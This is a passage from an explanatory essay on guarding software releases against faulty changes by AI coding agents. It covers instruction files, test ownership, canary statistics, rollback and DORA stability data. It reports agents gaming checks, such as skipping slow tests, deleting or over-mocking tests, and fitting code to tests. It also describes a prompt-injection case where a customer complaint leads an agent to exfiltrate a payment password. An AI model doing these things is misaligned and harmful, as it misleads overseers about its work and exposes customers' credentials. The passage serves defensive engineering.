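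**Expiry dates** help catch rules that were once right but no longer are. The title of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) indicates that an agent may follow an outdated instruction even when the code contradicts it. The release pipeline should check the date, because an agent might overlook it. Claude Code has a command that looks for outdated or contradictory instructions and proposes corrections, but applies them only if the user asks. The command is useful for finding rules that might need to be removed, but a person should decide which ones to remove.

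**A stated reason** costs little and can expose a weak rule. In Claude Code, the reason can go in a comment that the software removes before the agent reads the file:

```
<!--
Proposed by: billing agent, after ticket 2181
Reason: the slow tests took 40 minutes and passed
Owner: Hanna Berg
Expires: 30 days after approval
-->
Skip the slow integration tests when a change affects
only the wording or layout of invoices.
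```

The reason here is about time and one successful run, so the code owner can conclude that nobody has examined the risk. The owner should also check the reason against the test records.

None of the repository controls covers stored memory. The company can turn it off for agents that work on billing, or have someone inspect the notes regularly. Checking the notes both when an agent saves them and when it reuses them may also help. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checking skills at both points reduced harm in later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%.

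### When should an agent be free to edit?

Suppose Hanna is building a prototype on her own computer, with invented invoices and no access to production. If the agent writes itself a bad rule, she loses some time and can delete the rule. Requiring a colleague to approve each edit would probably waste more time than the mistakes. Edits can also be frequent. In the skills that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between versions was less than three days.

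Letting an agent edit its instructions freely also has benefits. An agent that can't record that a command has moved may try the old one in every session, and Hanna has to keep correcting it. Das and colleagues' agents completed more tasks after editing themselves, though their edits caused other problems. In a prototype, faster learning may be worth those problems.

This argument depends on the notes staying where they are. If the company decides to turn the prototype into a product, the agent may carry over a long file of rules that nobody has read, including shortcuts that were safe only with invented invoices. Hanna's team could start again with an empty instruction file and add back the rules it can justify. It would also have to clear the agent's stored memory, because notes stored there wouldn't appear in the repository.

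## Which release controls do not depend on who wrote the change?

If GitHub requires the slow integration tests before a merge, they run even when the agent has written itself a rule to skip them. Several other release controls also examine the code or its behavior in production, and don't need an author who can explain the change or fear the consequences. In principle they work as well on an agent's change as on Hanna's, but an author can still influence most of them.

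### Checks before release

An **automated test** runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The billing service's tests missed the refund fault, but a property-based test would have been more likely to catch it. This kind of test checks a rule, such as "a full refund equals the amount paid", on many random invoices. If the fractions of a cent are random, about a third of three-line invoices would break this rule, so testing twenty of them would almost certainly reveal the fault. AWS says Kiro can generate tests like this with hundreds of random inputs, but somebody still has to think of the rule.

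**Static analysis** looks for known problems in code without running it. AWS recommends scanning for passwords first, because that takes the fewest resources, then for insecure code and vulnerable libraries. It also suggests custom rules for faults that agents may introduce, such as placeholder passwords and error handling so broad that it hides failures. The company decides which findings block a release. In AWS's scheme, critical findings block the release, high-severity ones need a justification, and the team tracks medium ones.

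None of these scans would flag the refund code, because rounding each line is valid code. The team could add a rule that only one shared function may round money, and the scanner would then find the separate rounding in the refund code. But many scanners let an author silence a warning with a code comment, so someone else should approve those comments.

A **signed build record** shows which commit the software came from. The build service creates the record and signs it with a private key, and the deployment system refuses software without a valid record from the main branch. This would stop an agent from building an altered billing service on Hanna's computer and installing it through the deployment system. It wouldn't catch the refund fault, because the record would correctly show that the faulty software came from the approved commit. The agent may also be able to edit the file that lists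 the build steps. If one of those steps could read the private key, the agent could sign anything, so SLSA's highest build level requires the platform to keep the key out of reach of those steps.

### Who should own the tests?

The rounding change can't pass the old tests. One checks that three charges of 33.4 cents total 99 cents, so the agent has to change the expected total to 100. That edit is correct, but an agent could make the same kind of edit to get a faulty change through, and GitHub would show a successful check either way. AWS also warns that an agent asked to fix a bug might disable an unreliable test.

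Reports of agents tampering with tests in real projects are mostly anecdotes. Gene Kim, who co-wrote *Accelerate*, writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that he has seen AI use lead to "silently deleted tests", but he doesn't say how often.

Larger studies count edits to tests but don't establish why anyone made them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same repository, and allowing for the size of the change, the odds that a pull request touched test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent had helped with it. Agent-supported pull requests added tests more often, but their odds of deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower and their odds of modifying tests 24% to 30% lower.

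This is mildly reassuring, because widespread deletion of inconvenient tests would probably have raised the deletion figure. But the study covers only merged changes, so it omits any tampering that led a reviewer to reject the pull request. An agent can also make a test useless without deleting it.

One way to do this, often by accident, is to use too many mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real parts of a system. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks are often sensible, for example to avoid charging a real card during a test. But if the agent tests refunds with a mock that always returns the amount paid, the test will pass even when the real refund code returns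 99 cents.

The tests therefore need an owner other than the agent and its requester. A practical rule lets agents add tests freely but requires the owner's approval to change or delete an existing one. Since agents mostly add tests, this shouldn't create too much work. GitHub can also run the main branch's old tests against the new code. For the rounding change, the owner would see one failure, a mismatch between 99 and 100 cents, and could check it against the finance ticket.

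An agent can also leave the tests alone and write code that passes them without solving the problem, as many did in Vaid's experiments. Finance could keep some sample invoices where the agent can't read them, so the agent can't write code to fit them. To find useless tests, the team can break the refund code on purpose and see whether any test fails.

### Why GitHub waits before testing Copilot's code

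Running a test means running code the author wrote. Suppose someone pastes a customer's complaint into a ticket, and the complaint contains hidden instructions for the agent. The agent follows them and adds a test that sends the payment provider's password to an outside website. The password is sent when the test runs, possibly before anyone has reviewed the pull request.

This is why GitHub by default doesn't run automated workflows, including tests, on a Copilot pull request until a person approves them. GitHub explains that workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or permissions in the repository, depending on how the team has set them up. The approval is most useful if the person looks at the changed tests and workflow files first.

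Waiting for approval also makes it slower to find out whether Copilot's code works, so in March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip it. Approval is still required by default. The setting is tempting for a busy team. If the billing team merged 200 Copilot changes a week and each needed three rounds of tests, people would have to approve 600 test runs a week, and they would probably soon stop looking at the code before approving them.

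A team that skips the approval should give these early runs no passwords and no permission to change anything. Most tests of the rounding rule need neither. After somebody has read the change, the team can run the tests that contact the payment provider.

### How long does a partial release take to find a fault?

In a partial release, also called a canary release, the company sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares its results with the old version's. If the new version fails more often, the company withdraws it before most customers have used it. The company can do this without knowing who wrote the change or why it fails.

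However, small increases in errors take a lot of traffic to detect. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and the company wants to notice a rise to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500.

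The table shows how long this takes if 5% of requests go to the new version and the company compares them with an equal number on the old one. The small service receives 10,000 requests a day and the large one 100 a second.

| Errors rise from 0.1% to | Requests needed in each group | Small service | Large service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 days | 78 minutes |
| 1% | 1,060 | 2 days | 4 minutes |
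| 5% | 160 | 8 hours | Half a minute |

A small service can therefore use a partial release to catch a change that causes many errors, but not one that doubles a low error rate. At 200 changes a week, the billing team would merge more than 1,300 other changes during those 47 days. Comparing the new version with all the remaining traffic would cut the wait to about 32 days. Sending half of all requests to the new version would cut it to under five days, but would expose half the customers to the fault.

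More releases also mean more false alarms. At the 5% level, about 2.5% of harmless releases would show a significant rise in errors by chance, or five a week if the team releases 200 changes separately in that time. Checking the results every hour and stopping at the first bad reading would produce many more false alarms.

The refund fault wouldn't raise the error rate, because the service calculates a refund of 99 cents, sends it and reports success. To notice the problem, the company has to monitor something closer to what customers care about, such as whether each full refund matches the payment. One mismatch is enough to show a fault, so this check doesn't require a statistical comparison.

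Even so, a mismatch could take a while to appear. If the service makes 20 full refunds a day and 5% go through the new version, the new version handles one a day. If a third of those don't match, the company needs eight refunds, or about eight days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. Customers may also wait weeks before asking for a refund. Recalculating last month's refunds with the new code would be much faster and wouldn't affect any customers.

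For billing, the company should also assign each customer to one version instead of assigning each request separately. Otherwise a customer could open the same invoice twice and see 99 cents the first time and a dollar the second.

### What can a rollback undo?

With automatic rollback, the deployment system reinstalls the previous version when a measure such as the error rate passes a set limit. This suits agents' changes because it works even if nobody understands the new version. But it depends on the same measurements as a partial release, so the refund fault wouldn't trigger it.

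Suppose someone notices the fault after three days and rolls the service back by hand. New invoices will have the old totals again, but customers have already received and paid invoices for a dollar. The refund code is the same in both versions, so it will still refund those customers 99 cents. The company will have to find their invoices and correct the refunds separately.

Restoring the previous version of the software is even less effective when a change has deleted data. If the change removed a column of payment references from the database, the restored version may crash because it needs that column. A backup can bring back the references that existed when the company made it, but not those added since. A team can reduce this risk by splitting the work into two releases. The first stops using the column, and the second deletes it some weeks later, when nobody is likely to need the old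 version. Delaying invoice emails by an hour would at least leave time to cancel them.

**Narrow permissions** limit the damage that a rollback can't repair. The billing service could use a database account that can add invoices but not delete them, so a coding mistake by a person or an agent couldn't erase the invoice history through that account. This wouldn't prevent the missing cent, because the service must be able to pay refunds, but a daily refund limit would contain a much larger mistake. Permissions are often set in files that an agent can edit, and AWS warns that code written by agents can default to overly broad permissions. Someone other than the author should approve any change that widens permissions.

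### Forty changes in one release

Rollback and monitoring both become less useful when many changes go out together. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. If the billing team merges 200 changes a week and releases every working day, each release contains about 40. When errors rise, any of those 40 changes could be the cause, and rolling back the release to remove the faulty one also removes the other 39, perhaps including an urgent security fix.

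The team can find the faulty change by testing a version with half of the changes, then repeatedly halving the set that could contain the fault. With 40 changes, this takes up to six rounds. It is quick if a test can reproduce the fault, but if the only symptom is a slightly higher error rate, every round needs another partial release. The method can also mislead the team if two changes cause the fault together.

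Releasing changes one at a time would make faults much easier to trace. However, 200 separate releases a week would leave 50 minutes for each, even if they ran day and night. On the small service, the new version would receive about 17 requests in that time.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls as the number of code changes grew, and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

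### Has software delivery become less stable?

DORA's 2024 and 2025 surveys both linked AI use to less stable software delivery. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, its measure of how quickly and how often teams deliver changes. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted in June and July, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability.

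In the 2025 report, DORA measures instability by combining how often a deployment needs immediate repair with how often teams make unplanned deployments because of an incident. DORA also checked whether faster delivery made up for instability, for instance by letting teams repair faults sooner, and found no evidence that it did. Instability was still associated with more burnout and worse product performance.

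These results don't show that AI caused the instability. DORA compared people who were similar in other respects but used AI to different degrees, and it describes the results as comparisons, not effects. Its measure of AI adoption combined how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted it and how readily they turned to it. The measure didn't distinguish agents that open pull requests from tools that suggest a line of code.

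Respondents who used AI more also reported better code, which makes the instability harder to blame on code quality alone. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that more changes lead to instability when a company lacks strong automated tests and mature version control. This explanation fits the problem of 40 changes in one release, but the survey doesn't establish it. TechTarget quotes DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, as saying he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability.

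DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organisations will go through a temporary dip in stability and productivity before they benefit. It also says that nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be. That makes the prediction hard to test, because a company whose releases are still failing after two years could be in a long dip.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports some newer, more encouraging data from more than 22 million automated workflows run in August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells a service for running such workflows. Success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. But most teams weren't delivering much faster, even though activity on side branches had risen by 40% since the first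 quarter.

A successful workflow means the software passed its automated checks, not that it worked for customers. The success rate would also rise if agents had made the tests easier to pass, so it is a much better sign of stability in a company where agents can't change the tests on their own.
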